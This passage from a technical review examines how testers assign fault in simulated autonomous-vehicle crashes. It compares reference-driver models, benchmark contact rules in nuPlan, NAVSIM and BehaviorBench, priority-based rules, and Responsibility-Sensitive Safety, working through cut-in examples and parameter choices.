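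The researchers gave Autoware a safety shield that brakes hard when the estimated time to collision with any detected object falls below 2 seconds. They tested the shielded version in 34 of the 48 scenarios, including all 21 in which plain Autoware had crashed, and it crashed in 3. The shield relied on Autoware's own perception, so the original system must often have had enough information to brake but failed to use it in time.

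The researchers chose scenarios that leave little time to react, so the crash counts are not estimates of how often these systems fail in traffic. The table is also not a clean ranking, because Autoware ran in one simulator and the six agents in another, and the agents' low top speeds restricted the comparison to 14 km/h.

In every scenario, at least one system completed a run without a collision, which Tran and colleagues take as support for their avoidability labels. This shows that the collisions were physically avoidable, but not that a careful person would have avoided them. That claim still depends on the reference driver's delays, and the researchers left the effect of changing them to future work.

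### Reference drivers that brake but do not steer

The drivers in both UN models and in the oncoming-traffic tests respond only by braking, so a crash that a person could have avoided by changing lanes counts as unavoidable. Xiao and colleagues similarly note that a driver who can only slow down has fewer ways to resolve a conflict at a roundabout.

In the cut-in example, steering would hardly change the result. After a delay of 1.15 seconds, the Japanese driver has 0.35 seconds left in the 12 m case. Moving aside by a car's width in that time would require a sideways acceleration of about 29 m/s², which no ordinary car can achieve.

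Steering matters much more at high closing speeds. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a stopped car. The driver in the Japanese model covers 34.5 m before the brakes act and then needs another 59 m to stop, about 94 m in total. With the same delay, a driver who steers at 5 m/s² needs only 0.85 seconds to move 1.8 m sideways, so about 60 m is enough. If the stopped car is between 60 m and 94 m away and the next lane is free, the crash counts as unavoidable under the braking model, even though the policy should have changed lanes.

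Tran and colleagues defend a braking-only reference as a minimum standard, since every system can brake, whereas steering safely requires more from its perception, planning and control. A crash that ordinary braking would have prevented is therefore strong evidence of a genuine failure, but the test is weak evidence that other crashes were unavoidable.

A tester can more accurately label the remaining crashes "not avoidable by this driver's braking" instead of "unavoidable". A search for a collision-free path will show which of them could have been avoided by steering. The tester still has to judge whether a careful person would have tried it, since a swerve into the next lane can cause another crash. The UN regulation requires a system to avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another, and it does not limit this duty to braking.

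### Models written for motorways

The UN models describe a driver on a road without pedestrians, cyclists, junctions or oncoming traffic. Generated crashes often involve all of these. Even for the roads the regulation covers, *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) criticises the three UN situations for assuming particular parameters without further consideration. Describing a cut-in by its starting distance, speeds and sideways velocity may leave out what made a generated crash dangerous, such as the car braking immediately after it pulls in.

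Some parts of the models are easier to transfer than others. The time a person needs to move a foot to the brake should be much the same in a city as on a motorway, but the moment at which a person notices a danger depends on what the danger looks like. A wandering limit of 0.375 m can't be used to determine when a driver would notice a pedestrian stepping off a kerb. The oncoming-traffic tests show that researchers can replace this part of the model, but the replacement is their own assumption, and the attribution rate will depend on it.

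For crashes in a city, the tester should state which event starts the reference driver's reaction time, and repeat the test with an earlier and a later event. The tester should also limit the reference driver to what a person could have seen. A reference driver given the exact position of a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van would make the policy look worse than it was.

### Too lenient for a machine, or too strict

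One objection to a human standard is that it excuses a policy that reacts no faster than a person, even though a computer could react faster. The regulation partly reflects this objection in stating that systems may prevent some collisions that a human could not. Its original text, reproduced by the legal research site Lexploria, also required a system to do at least as well as a competent and careful driver in conditions the text did not specify. The cut-in rule, with its delay of 0.35 seconds, is stricter than that minimum.

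The models may even be too lenient by human standards. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* tested both UN driver models on 38 cut-in near-crashes from SHRP2, a study that recorded people's everyday driving. The human drivers had avoided a collision in every case. One of the models generally braked later than they had and crashed in three. A policy that behaved like this model would have passed the test despite doing worse than the human drivers.

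This evidence is biased because a collection of near-crashes includes only drivers who avoided crashing. Some careful drivers might have crashed in the same situations, so the model's three crashes do not prove that it is worse than a typical careful driver. They are still a reason to check its parameters against real emergencies before treating them as a measurement of human ability.

A human standard can also be too strict for a machine where people avoid trouble by anticipating it. Suppose, with the speeds of the earlier example, that a car drifts sideways at 1 m/s and enters the ego vehicle's lane 9 m ahead. The fuzzy driver is already braking by then and avoids the crash. A policy that brakes as hard and builds up its braking at the same rate, but starts to react only when the car reaches the lane line, hits it, even though the policy's delay of 0.35 seconds is shorter than the human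 model's.

The regulation requires systems to show anticipatory behaviour and names cutting-in vehicles as an example, so a policy can be judged on foresight even if it met the emergency requirement for its reaction time. The result is useful to a tester looking for defects because it identifies a missing skill. It is harder to decide how much caution to demand without holding up traffic.

A tester can answer some of these objections without changing the reference driver. They can report the longest delay that would still have avoided the crash, as in the earlier hand calculation, instead of only whether one driver crashed. Readers who think 1.15 seconds is too generous for a machine, or too demanding for a person, can then apply their own limit to the same crashes.

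## Assigning fault from the position and manoeuvres of the vehicles

Rerunning a crash with a reference driver requires a working simulator and several assumptions about how people react. Many benchmarks use a much simpler test that examines only the moment of contact. They apply a fixed rule to the two road users' speeds, positions and lanes to determine whether the crash is an at-fault collision, meaning one blamed on the ego vehicle.

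### The contact rule in nuPlan and its descendants

The nuPlan benchmark helped make this kind of rule common, and *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* gives a version with every threshold stated. It belongs to BehaviorBench, a benchmark that places driving policies in traffic scenes from Waymo's recordings. For a collision between the ego vehicle and another vehicle, the steps are:

1. If the ego vehicle is moving at less than 0.1 m/s, it counts as stationary and is not at fault.
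2. If the other vehicle is moving at less than 0.1 m/s, the ego vehicle must have driven into it and is at fault.
3. If the other vehicle is ahead and the gap is closing at more than 0.5 m/s, the ego vehicle is at fault. "Ahead" means inside a 60-degree cone in front of the ego vehicle.
4. In all other cases, the ego vehicle is at fault only if it was changing lanes. These are mostly contacts from the side or from behind, where "behind" means a 30-degree sector at the rear.

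The ego vehicle counts as changing lanes if it overlaps at least two lanes and is drifting sideways by more than 0.3 m relative to its heading. Requiring both conditions avoids blaming a car that touches a second lane only because the road is narrow or curved. The 30-degree threshold has little effect, because contacts from the side and from behind lead to the same result.

Under one rule, the ego vehicle is at fault for any contact with a pedestrian or cyclist. BehaviorBench, like nuPlan, replays the recorded movements of these road users. Taken literally, the rule puts the policy at fault even when a replayed cyclist rides into a car that has already stopped, or when a pedestrian walks into the car's side, as happened in the crosswalk search by Corso and colleagues. Such a rule is defensible because people outside a car have little protection and a policy should keep well clear of them,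 but it sets a standard of caution and does not identify who made the mistake.

### What an at-fault collision does to a score

In nuPlan, the score for a scene is the product of several multipliers and a weighted average. Karnchanachari and colleagues set the at-fault multiplier to 0, 0.5 or 1. The other multipliers cover staying on the drivable area, making progress and driving in the right direction. The average covers time to collision (weight 5), progress along the route (5), speed limits (4) and comfort (2).

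Suppose a policy does everything correctly except that it covers only 80% of the expected distance. Its score is

(5 + 5 × 0.8 + 4 + 2) / 16 ≈ 0.94.

An at-fault multiplier of 0.5 reduces the policy's score from 0.94 to 0.47, and a multiplier of 0 reduces it to 0. If the rule assigns fault to the other driver, the multiplier stays at 1 and the score can stay at 0.94.

NAVSIM, a benchmark built on nuPlan's recordings, applies the same idea to plans that cover four seconds. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FlowR2A*, describe its scoring in detail. The ego vehicle follows its plan while the other road users replay their recorded movements, and the program checks for overlap every tenth of a second. A collision is at fault if the ego vehicle hits something in front of it or something stationary. A side contact is at fault if the ego vehicle is in more than one lane or off the drivable area.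 The no-at-fault-collision term, NC, is 0 after an at-fault collision with a road user, 0.5 after one with a static object, and 1 otherwise. The score in the first version is

NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12,

where DAC is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 if it does not, EP is progress, TTC is time to collision and C is comfort.

Hitting a static object usually lowers the score by more than half. The program computes the TTC term by projecting the ego vehicle forward for one second at constant speed, and gives 0 if the projected vehicle makes an at-fault contact. A car about to hit a traffic cone will normally fail this check just before impact. With 80% progress and full comfort, that failure lowers the average from 0.92 to 0.5, and NC halves it to 0.25.

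NAVSIM's second version has a filter for failures that the scene made unavoidable. If the recorded human drive fails a scoring term in the same scene, the policy gets full marks for that term. The filter should seldom excuse a collision in unaltered recordings, because human drives rarely crash in their original traffic. A tester who applied it to generated crashes would be replaying the human drive against an adversary the driver never encountered. The filter would excuse the policy whenever the replayed drive also crashed, even if a person who could see the adversary would have braked.

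In BehaviorBench, an at-fault collision reduces the score to zero. Any other collision does too, because the run ends at the first contact and the score requires the ego vehicle to reach its goal. The fault rule therefore affects the separately reported rate of at-fault collisions but not the combined score.

Benchmarks with replayed traffic need some exemption for contact from behind, because replayed cars do not brake for the ego vehicle. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, introduced a benchmark of unusual driving scenes with a similar collision term. This term checks five-second plans against replayed traffic and multiplies the rest of the score. The models tested averaged between 88.87 and 96.84 out of 100 on it. They acknowledge that this kind of scoring cannot assess how the policy and other drivers would react to each other.

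### The cut-in under the contact rule

In the cut-in example, both cars are moving, the other car is directly ahead, and the gap is closing at 8 m/s. The rule therefore assigns fault to the ego vehicle in all three cases, even when the other car pulled in 3.5 m ahead. It does not account for when the other car entered the lane.

| Gap at entry | Policy does nothing | Policy brakes at once at 8 m/s² |
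|---|---|---|
| 20 m | At-fault collision at 8 m/s | No collision |
| 12 m | At-fault collision at 8 m/s | No collision |
| 3.5 m | At-fault collision at 8 m/s | At-fault collision at 2.8 m/s |

In the last row, a policy that brakes perfectly gets the same label as one that ignores the other car, and could lose its whole score for the scene in nuPlan.

An even more reckless cut-in can have the opposite result. Suppose the other car moves across so late that the two cars touch side by side, with the other car's centre 2 m ahead of the ego vehicle's and 1.8 m to the side. If the program measures the angle between the two centres, the other car is about 42 degrees off the ego vehicle's heading, outside the front cone. The rule treats this as a side contact and assigns no fault to the ego vehicle, which has stayed in its lane. If the other car had pulled in slightly earlier, with 3.5 m to spare,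 the rule would have put the ego vehicle at fault.

### Where the contact rule blames the wrong driver

The ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s on an otherwise empty road, with another car 20 m behind it at the same speed. The policy brakes to a stop at 8 m/s² for no reason. The driver behind travels 23 m in the 1.15 seconds before braking equally hard. Both cars need the same distance to stop once they brake, so the following car is 3 m short of the space it needs and hits the ego vehicle at about 6.9 m/s. The ego vehicle has already stopped by then, so it is not at fault under the first step of the rule.

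In nuPlan, the policy may lose points for comfort and progress, but comfort accounts for only 2 of the 16 points in the average. Milder hesitation can also cause crashes. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* compared three driving styles of one trained policy and found that the cautious style collided slightly more often than the normal one. The paper attributes this to hesitation in dense traffic, which can create dangerous situations.

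A fault rule can encourage this behaviour if developers train a policy on it. Zhang and colleagues show a scene in which the ego vehicle must either hit the car in front or let the car behind hit it. Their driving policy, which lost the same reward for any collision, hit the car in front. A policy that loses reward only for at-fault collisions would lose less by letting the car behind hit it, and could learn to brake more readily than is safe. The planner in *FlowR2A* learns from NAVSIM's no-at-fault-collision term, although NAVSIM also rewards progress, which discourages unnecessary stops.

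In a side impact at a junction, the rule can assign fault to the driver who had priority, whichever vehicle that is. Suppose the ego vehicle runs a stop sign and a car on the main road hits it in the side. The other car is at roughly 90 degrees to the ego vehicle's heading, so the rule treats this as a side contact and clears the ego vehicle because it was following its own lane. If another car runs the stop sign instead and the ego vehicle's front hits its side, the rule treats this as a front contact and assigns fault to the ego vehicle.

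When two cars' paths cross, a small difference in timing decides which car hits the other, but it doesn't change which one had to give way. A car 4.5 m long that crosses at 10 m/s blocks the path of a car 1.8 m wide for about 0.6 seconds. If the ego vehicle arrives during that time, it hits the other car, and if it arrives slightly earlier, the other car hits it.

Other terms can correct part of this error. In the second version of NAVSIM, a policy that drives through a red light scores zero whichever part of the car is hit. Its published list of terms contains nothing similar for stop signs. BehaviorBench does not yet simulate traffic lights or stop signs, so a tester would have to extend the simulator to add a priority rule.

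Under this rule, a policy's score does not improve when it swerves into a milder crash to avoid a worse one. Suppose a car ahead of the ego vehicle changes lanes and reveals a stationary car. The ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s and has no room to stop, so it swerves and scrapes a car moving at the same speed in the next lane. The sideways speed at contact might be 2 m/s, compared with a closing speed of 20 m/s if it had stayed in its lane. The rule blames the ego vehicle either way, because the swerve counts as a lane change and hitting a stationary car is always the ego vehicle's responsibility.

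A rule that considers only the two cars in contact blames the ego vehicle for swerving into a car that had done nothing wrong. That is defensible, but the rule also blames the ego vehicle when an adversary forced the swerve. It cannot blame the adversary, which was not part of the collision.

### Fault based on priority and traffic law

Right of way can settle fault in junction crashes where the positions of the cars point to the wrong vehicle. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, the survey by Li, Sifakis and colleagues, uses the example of a car on a main road whose policy assumes that vehicles on side roads will obey their stop signs. If one of those vehicles fails to stop and causes an accident, the survey does not count this as a failure of the policy.

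They propose choosing the test so that fault is settled in advance. In what they call an adverse scenario, the ego vehicle has lower priority than the vehicles it meets. The others only have to follow the traffic rules and need not take the ego vehicle into account, so the tester can fix their movements before the run. Any collision is then the responsibility of the ego vehicle. (One sentence in the paper gives priority to the ego vehicle instead, which contradicts the rest of the argument.)

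This works only if the test requires the policy to do something. In one of their examples, the ego vehicle merges into a main road at a constant speed v_e from a distance x_e, while another car approaches the merge point at speed v_a from a distance x_a. If a critical zone extends a distance d on either side of the merge point, the cars can collide only when

|x_e / v_e − x_a / v_a| ≤ d / v_e + d / v_a.

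If the two vehicles travel at equal speeds and d = 5 m, their distances from the merge point must differ by no more than 10 m. Outside that range, a policy that never gives way will pass the test by luck.

Priority also has limits. Suppose the ego vehicle enters the main road while the other car is 100 m away, and then a queue ahead forces it to stop. At 15 m/s, the other car arrives after nearly seven seconds. If the tester has fixed the other car's movement in advance, that car hits a stationary vehicle that its driver could have seen all along. A tester who automatically blames the ego vehicle would count this as a failure to give way, although many people would blame the other driver for not braking.

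Priority can also change during a manoeuvre. A driver changing lanes has to give way to traffic already in the new lane, but once the change is complete, the driver behind has to keep a safe distance. Fault is easy to assign for the cut-in at 3.5 m, where the other driver is to blame, and for the one at 20 m, where the ego vehicle is. The 12 m case is harder because it depends on how much space a driver must leave when changing lanes, and a general duty to give way does not specify that. The safe distances in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety provide a figure for it.

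A program needs more than the positions of the cars to check which one had priority. Priority at a junction depends on what the lanes and signs on the map mean, and the programming interfaces of simulators such as CARLA often do not provide this information. Li, Sifakis and colleagues report that most test methods either ignore traffic rules or check only simple ones, such as stopping at a red light. Some researchers ask a language model to decide who was responsible, but its answers can differ from human judgement.

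Adversaries that react to the ego vehicle are hard to keep within the rules, even when fault is settled. In one study that the survey cites, adversaries trained by reinforcement learning produced 256 to 290 accidents, of which 5.9% to 36.7% could not be attributed to the ego vehicle.

### Rewarding the adversary for the other car's mistakes

Another approach is to include fault in the search itself, so that an adversary gains nothing by ramming. Zhang and colleagues gave their highway adversary a reward of 1 for a crash that was the ego vehicle's fault, or 0.5 if the ego vehicle had tried to avoid the crash, and penalties of the same size for a crash that was another car's fault. The rewards and penalties were smaller when the two cars shared responsibility. The adversary also received a penalty of 0.05 per time step, which encouraged it to cause a crash quickly.

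The crash did not have to involve the adversary, so the adversary could provoke the ego vehicle into hitting a bystander. The following totals add up the crash categories for a million episodes in each setting.

| Cars on the road | At fault, no adversary | At fault, with adversary | Of these, ego vehicle hit a bystander | Blamed on the other car, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51 | 1,172 | 96 | 657 |
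| 15 | 69 | 755 | 45 | 448 |
| 20 | 45 | 677 | 55 | 598 |

The second and third columns include crashes in which the ego vehicle tried to avoid the collision. The adversary increased at-fault crashes by a factor of 11 to 23, and the effect was weaker in denser traffic. Of the crashes in the table that involved an adversary, 36% to 47% were blamed on the other car. The real share may be higher, because the paper does not report crashes in which the other car was at fault and took no evasive action.

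The reward's accuracy also depends on the fault rule, which considered only a single moment before impact. Because the simulator advanced in steps of one second, two cars closing at 8 m/s could get up to 8 m closer after that moment, so the rule could miss most of a late cut-in. Rewarding an adversary for the ego vehicle's faults also pushes it towards crashes that the rule wrongly blames on the ego vehicle, because these earn the same reward as real mistakes. A high count of at-fault crashes from such a search therefore needs a separate check, such as a rerun with a reference driver.

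### Letting the policy drive every car

A tester can avoid much of the argument about fault by having the system under test control every vehicle. If two copies of the same policy collide, at least one of them probably made a mistake, and the developer is responsible for both. DoppelTest, a method described by Li, Sifakis and colleagues, does this and starts all vehicles from rest, so the generator can't begin a scene with an emergency that no policy could escape.

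Fault was settled in DoppelTest's crashes, but counting each one as a separate failure would overstate the number of defects. Of the 330 scenarios it generated, 52 ended in an accident, but the survey reports that only 4 of these were distinct. The other 48 repeated the same situations and differed only in objects that did not affect the ego vehicle's driving.

A policy may also avoid copies of itself more easily than it avoids other cars. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* tested policies trained by self-play, in which one network learns to drive by controlling all the cars in a scene. With a simple reward, the policy's at-fault collision rate was almost zero when copies of the policy drove the other cars. The rate was about ten times as high against cars driven by the Intelligent Driver Model, and it did not fall steadily as training continued. Testing the policy only against its copies would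 have missed most of this weakness. Policies trained on human driving may be less adapted to their own copies, but the copies could still share habits that make collisions between them rare.

Such a test also leaves out mistakes that only other drivers make. If the policy never cuts in at 12 m, no copy of it will either, so the tester learns nothing about how the policy would respond to such a cut-in. The test can reveal defects in the policy, but passing it is weak evidence that the policy copes well with human drivers.

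### Fault and cause

Fault and cause are easy to confuse because many crashes involve both. The needless brake caused a crash, but the ego vehicle is not at fault under the contact rule. Rerunning the scenario with different driving can test whether the policy's behaviour made a difference, which can't be determined from a fault rule.

A developer also needs to know which part of the software failed. If the policy does nothing after the cut-in at 20 m, the perception module may have missed the other car, or the prediction module may have predicted that it would stay in its lane. The planner may not have called for braking, or the controller may have failed to carry it out. Each of these faults needs a different repair, but they all lead to the same crash and the same fault label.

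The planner in *FlowR2A* failed for different reasons in two scenes. It generates 60 possible trajectories, and a separate network selects one. In one scene, the ego vehicle collided with a vehicle that the perception network had missed and that became visible only partway through the planned trajectory. In the other, the selection network chose an unsafe trajectory although safer ones were available. More accurate selection would fix the second failure but probably not the first.

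To find the responsible part, the tester can rerun the crash and replace one part at a time with an ideal version. Giving the policy the true positions of all vehicles tests perception, and giving it the adversary's actual future path tests prediction. If only one of these changes prevents the crash, the part it replaced is the obvious place to start. The result is less clear when several changes each prevent the crash. In the cut-in at 12 m, the ego vehicle might avoid the crash either by detecting the other car half a second earlier or by braking harder, and the developer can choose which to improve. No predictor could know the future path exactly, so a crash that only perfect prediction prevents may not mean the prediction software is defective.

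## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety as a test of blame

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns the duty to leave other drivers enough room into distances that a program can compute. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), researchers at Mobileye, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues started from the duty of care in tort law, under which people should take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Drivers can't always avoid a crash, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway has no escape if the cars around it close in. The researchers therefore wanted a car that never causes a crash and compensates for reasonable mistakes by others. They summarised this in five rules: don't hit someone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, be careful where visibility is poor,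 and avoid a crash whenever you can without causing another.

### The safe distance behind another car

The safe distance must allow the rear car to stop in the worst case that its driver should reasonably expect. The front car brakes without warning at up to b_max. The rear driver needs a response time ρ, during which the rear car may even be speeding up at a rate a. It then brakes at no less than b_min until it stops. With v_r for the rear car's speed and v_f for the front car's, the safe distance is

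d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers, and the last is the distance the front car covers.

The formula considers only where the cars stop, which is enough because the rear car brakes more gently than the front one. If the cars ever reach the same speed, the front car is slower from then on, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at the start or at the end.

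Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the values to regulators. Suppose the response time is 1 second, the rear car may accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and the two braking rates are 4 and 8 m/s². For the cut-in example, where the cars travel at 20 and 12 m/s, the safe distance is

20 + 1.5 + 23² / 8 − 12² / 16 ≈ 78.6 m.

Gentle braking at 4 m/s² accounts for 66 m of this distance. The other car was much too close in all three cases, even when it entered the lane 20 m ahead.

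### The moment danger begins

Two cars side by side are too close along the road but may still be far enough apart across it, so RSS also defines a safe lateral distance. Each car may drift towards the other during the response time, with a sideways acceleration of up to a, and then brakes sideways at b until it stops drifting. With s for a car's sideways speed towards the other, it covers

s ρ + ½ a ρ² + (s + a ρ)² / (2 b).

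The safe lateral distance is the sum of this quantity for both cars plus a small margin μ, which allows for the slight wobble of normal driving. The values of a and b are much smaller here than in the formula for distance along the road.

Two cars are in danger only when both distances are unsafe. The moment this begins is the danger threshold, and what each driver then has to do, called the proper response, depends on which distance became unsafe last:

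- If it was the distance along the road, the rear car may not accelerate faster than a during the response time, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the distance is safe again. The front car may brake, but no harder than b_max.
- If it was the lateral distance, both cars must stop moving towards each other once the response time is over. Neither has to slow down.

A driver who does not give the proper response is responsible for the crash.

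### Why two compliant drivers cannot collide

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that in any collision, at least one driver failed to follow the proper response. Two cars that start out of danger can't collide without first crossing the danger threshold. When they cross it, either the longitudinal or the lateral distance has only just become unsafe, so there is still just enough room for the proper response to prevent a collision, even in the worst case. If both drivers respond properly, the situation becomes safe again or the cars stop closing in on each other. The same reasoning applies each time danger begins again.

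The proof considers cars in pairs, so it also requires that a driver's duties towards different cars never conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues illustrate this with a rule they rejected, under which a driver would have to speed up when another car approached quickly from behind. If the car ahead were braking, the driver would then have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

The RSS proof assumes that the cars start out of danger, but some generated crashes put them in danger from the first frame. Suppose the log begins with the other car 12 m ahead in the ego vehicle's lane. If that car has just cut in, its driver is responsible for the danger, but if the ego vehicle came up behind it, the ego vehicle should already have been braking. Before applying RSS, a tester needs a log that goes back to the danger threshold.

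RSS also settles the earlier case in which the ego vehicle pulls onto a main road and a queue stops it in front of a car with priority. That car was 100 m away, travelling at 15 m/s, and its driver needed about 57 m to stop with the values above. Under RSS, priority does not entitle a driver to hit a vehicle that entered the road at a safe distance, so the other driver has to brake and is responsible for failing to. The same principle applies to a car stuck in a junction when the lights change.

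For pedestrians, RSS is less strict on the ego vehicle than a rule that always assigns it fault. If a car enters a pedestrian's path from far enough away and the pedestrian runs into it anyway, the pedestrian is responsible. Assuming a delay of half a second and an acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that a car must be able to stay 0.5 m away from someone standing still. (For someone running at 10 km/h they give about 15 m, but the formula gives about 5 m.)

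Hidden road users can lead to a crash for which nobody is clearly responsible. For example, the ego vehicle follows a car at the same speed and a safe distance. The car ahead swerves at the last moment, and the ego vehicle hits a stationary vehicle that the car had hidden from view. The ego driver was entitled to assume that the car ahead was keeping a safe distance from whatever was in front of it. That car was not doing so, but it was not involved in the collision. If the ego vehicle could have swerved safely, it had a duty to do so.

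Normal driving would be impossible if drivers had to assume that every car ahead might be hiding a stationary vehicle. At 30 m/s with braking of 10 m/s², a driver would have to stay 45 m behind the car in front, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that motorway drivers often keep much less. Even without that assumption, this crash would not happen if everyone followed the rules, because the driver who swerved would have braked in time. When a search produces such a crash, the tester therefore has to examine how the swerving car was driven, even though it was not hit.

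### The cut-in under RSS

Before the cut-in, the two cars are already too close along the road but safely apart sideways. Suppose the other car drifts towards the ego vehicle's lane at 1 m/s, and the lateral limits are 0.2 m/s² for acceleration and 0.8 m/s² for braking. The safe lateral distance is about 2.1 m plus the margin. Two cars 1.8 m wide, each centred in neighbouring 3.5 m lanes, are only 1.7 m apart, so danger begins as soon as the car starts to drift.

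The lateral distance became unsafe last, so both drivers have to stop moving sideways towards each other. The ego vehicle is not moving sideways, so it already meets the basic proper response. A policy that never brakes complies in all three cases, and the other driver alone is responsible.

RSS has a further duty for this situation. If the other driver has broken the rules and the ego vehicle can still escape legally, it must do so. A legal escape has to meet several conditions:

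- It avoids a collision if the other car continues with its current motion.
- It ends with the two cars out of danger.
- It stays within the limits on acceleration and braking, including braking of up to 8 m/s².
- It starts with an action that respects the ego vehicle's duties to everyone else.

The other driver has one second from the start of the drift to stop moving sideways. Their car reaches the lane line after 0.85 seconds, so the driver is in breach from 0.15 seconds after entry. In the 12 m case, the gap is then 10.8 m. If the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² for 1.75 seconds, it slows to 6 m/s and is 9 m behind the other car, just over the safe distance of 8.6 m. The ego vehicle could therefore have escaped legally, so a policy that did nothing shares the responsibility. In the 3.5 m case, the remaining 2.3 m is too short for braking, and the lateral limit rules out a quick swerve.

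| Gap at entry | Responsible under the basic response | Responsible when the ego vehicle must also escape if it can | The same, if it has 1 s to react |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | Other driver | Both | Both |
| 12 m | Other driver | Both | Other driver |
| 3.5 m | Other driver | Other driver | Other driver |

The last column is necessary because the definition of the duty to escape does not include a response time. If the tester allows the policy the same one-second response time as everyone else, only 2.8 m remains in the 12 m case, and the ego vehicle can no longer escape. The UN regulation on lane keeping requires an automated system to avoid this crash, so allowing the full second is more lenient than the regulation.

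### Using RSS to filter generated crashes

Two studies have built rules of this kind into a crash search, one to judge the ego vehicle's behaviour and one to judge the adversary's. Corso and colleagues applied RSS in the crosswalk search described earlier. At each time step, they checked whether the car was responding properly to the pedestrian. A collision counted as a failure, and earned the search its reward, only if the share of improper steps exceeded a set threshold. (As printed, their formula reduces the reward when the car behaves worse in a run without a qualifying crash. This contradicts their stated reasoning and is probably a misprint.)

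Corso and colleagues sampled 1,000 sequences of pedestrian movements and sensor noise with the ordinary reward and with the RSS reward. Most crashes found with the ordinary reward were not the car's fault. With the RSS reward, every crash included some improper behaviour, and in most the car behaved improperly for more than 25% of the time. The paper charts both distributions but does not report what share of the ordinary crashes the RSS rule would have discarded.

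A threshold on the share of improper steps can give different verdicts on the same behavior, depending on the length of the recording. If the policy does nothing for the last 2.5 seconds before a crash, it behaves improperly for half of a 5-second scene but only a quarter of a 10-second one. The number of seconds of improper behavior would be a better measure.

Corso and colleagues used only the basic responses, without the duty to escape. In one of their examples, the car brakes hard but the pedestrian still hits its front corner, and the car's behaviour counts as proper at every step. This is reasonable for a car that did all it could, but the same simplified rules would also clear a policy that made no attempt to avoid the cut-in at 12 m.

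Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, used a safe-distance rule to judge the adversary instead. They tested two driving policies on a simulated two-lane highway with one other car, and discarded a collision if the other car did any of the following:

- It cut in closer than the safe distance.
- It braked in front of the ego vehicle when the gap was already unsafe.
- It accelerated in the ego vehicle's lane while behind it.

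Their safe-distance formula assumes that both cars brake at 5 m/s² and that the ego vehicle responds within 0.2 seconds, and it requires at least 5 m to remain between the cars. It doesn't include acceleration during the response time.

The search first trains the adversary by reinforcement learning, with a bonus of 30 points for a valid crash and a penalty for an invalid one that grows the more the adversary violated the safe distance. A genetic algorithm then varies the starting positions, lanes and speeds while replaying the adversary's recorded actions. With the same 4,000 simulations, the full method found 60% to 70% more valid failures than the learning stage alone. Humeniuk and colleagues then grouped about 200 distinct failures per policy into about 12 patterns, including failures to brake behind a slowing car and lane changes into an occupied space.

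These results show how to find more crashes that pass the rule, but not how many crashes fail it. Humeniuk and colleagues do not report what share of crashes the rule discarded for any method, although one of their baselines rewarded every collision and would have been a natural comparison.

The rule also doesn't account for what the ego vehicle did. In the cut-in example, the safe distance is 34.6 m, so the rule discards all three crashes. Even the Japanese reference driver avoids the crash at 20 m, but a developer using this filter would never see that failure.

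### How the assumed values change the verdict

Each study chose its own braking rates and response times, and the safe distance varies widely with them. Hasuo's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) gives another set of values, from a study that calibrated RSS with recordings of human driving. The response time is 0.3 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s², and the braking rates are 4 and 8 m/s².

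| Values | Safe distance behind the car at 12 m/s | Safe distance behind a car at 20 m/s | Cut-ins closer than the safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s response, braking of 4 and 8 m/s² | 78.6 m | 62.6 m | 20 m, 12 m, 3.5 m |
| Hasuo | 50.1 m | 34.1 m | 20 m, 12 m, 3.5 m |
| Humeniuk and colleagues | 34.6 m | 9 m | 20 m, 12 m, 3.5 m |
| Corso and colleagues | 18.7 m | 0 m | 12 m, 3.5 m |

With Corso and colleagues' values, the cut-in at 20 m is legal. The distance becomes unsafe a fraction of a second later, and the ego vehicle, now the rear car, must brake at 6.9 m/s². A policy that does nothing is solely responsible for the crash, whereas with the first set of values and the basic response it was not at fault.

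The value in the last row is zero because Corso and colleagues assumed the same braking for both cars and no response time, since their simulated policy had no built-in delay. If two cars travel at the same speed and brake identically at the same instant, any gap is safe. They chose these values for a pedestrian crossing, and on a motorway the same values would classify driving bumper to bumper as safe. They warn that industrial users should choose the values with care, because they affect which failures the search finds.

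The values in the first row have the opposite problem. For two cars at 30 m/s, they give a safe distance of 111 m, or 3.7 seconds of driving, which is far more than motorway drivers usually leave. A tester who used them would judge most cars on an ordinary motorway to be in danger, and could blame almost any rear-end crash on the car behind.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that assuming very hard braking by the front car covers nearly every emergency but demands extremely defensive driving. With no limit on that braking, a driver would have to treat every car ahead as stationary. They argue that regulators should set the assumed values, which could differ between human drivers and computers and between dry and icy roads.

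Hasuo describes the work on IEEE 2846, an industry standard on the assumptions that safety models for automated driving make about other road users, as an important effort in this direction. A common set of assumptions would make it harder for a developer to choose values that clear its own policy of blame. Until a tester has such a set, it should at least fix the values before looking at the crashes and report whether the verdicts change under another plausible set.

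### Compliance, causation and avoidable crashes

Even with agreed values, a policy can follow the rules and still cause a crash through bad driving. In the earlier example of a needless stop, the other car was only 20 m behind the ego vehicle at 20 m/s. The safe distance is 62.6 m, so the driver behind should already have been braking, and the ego vehicle braked no harder than the 8 m/s² allowed to the car in front. Under RSS, as under the contact rule, only the driver behind is to blame.

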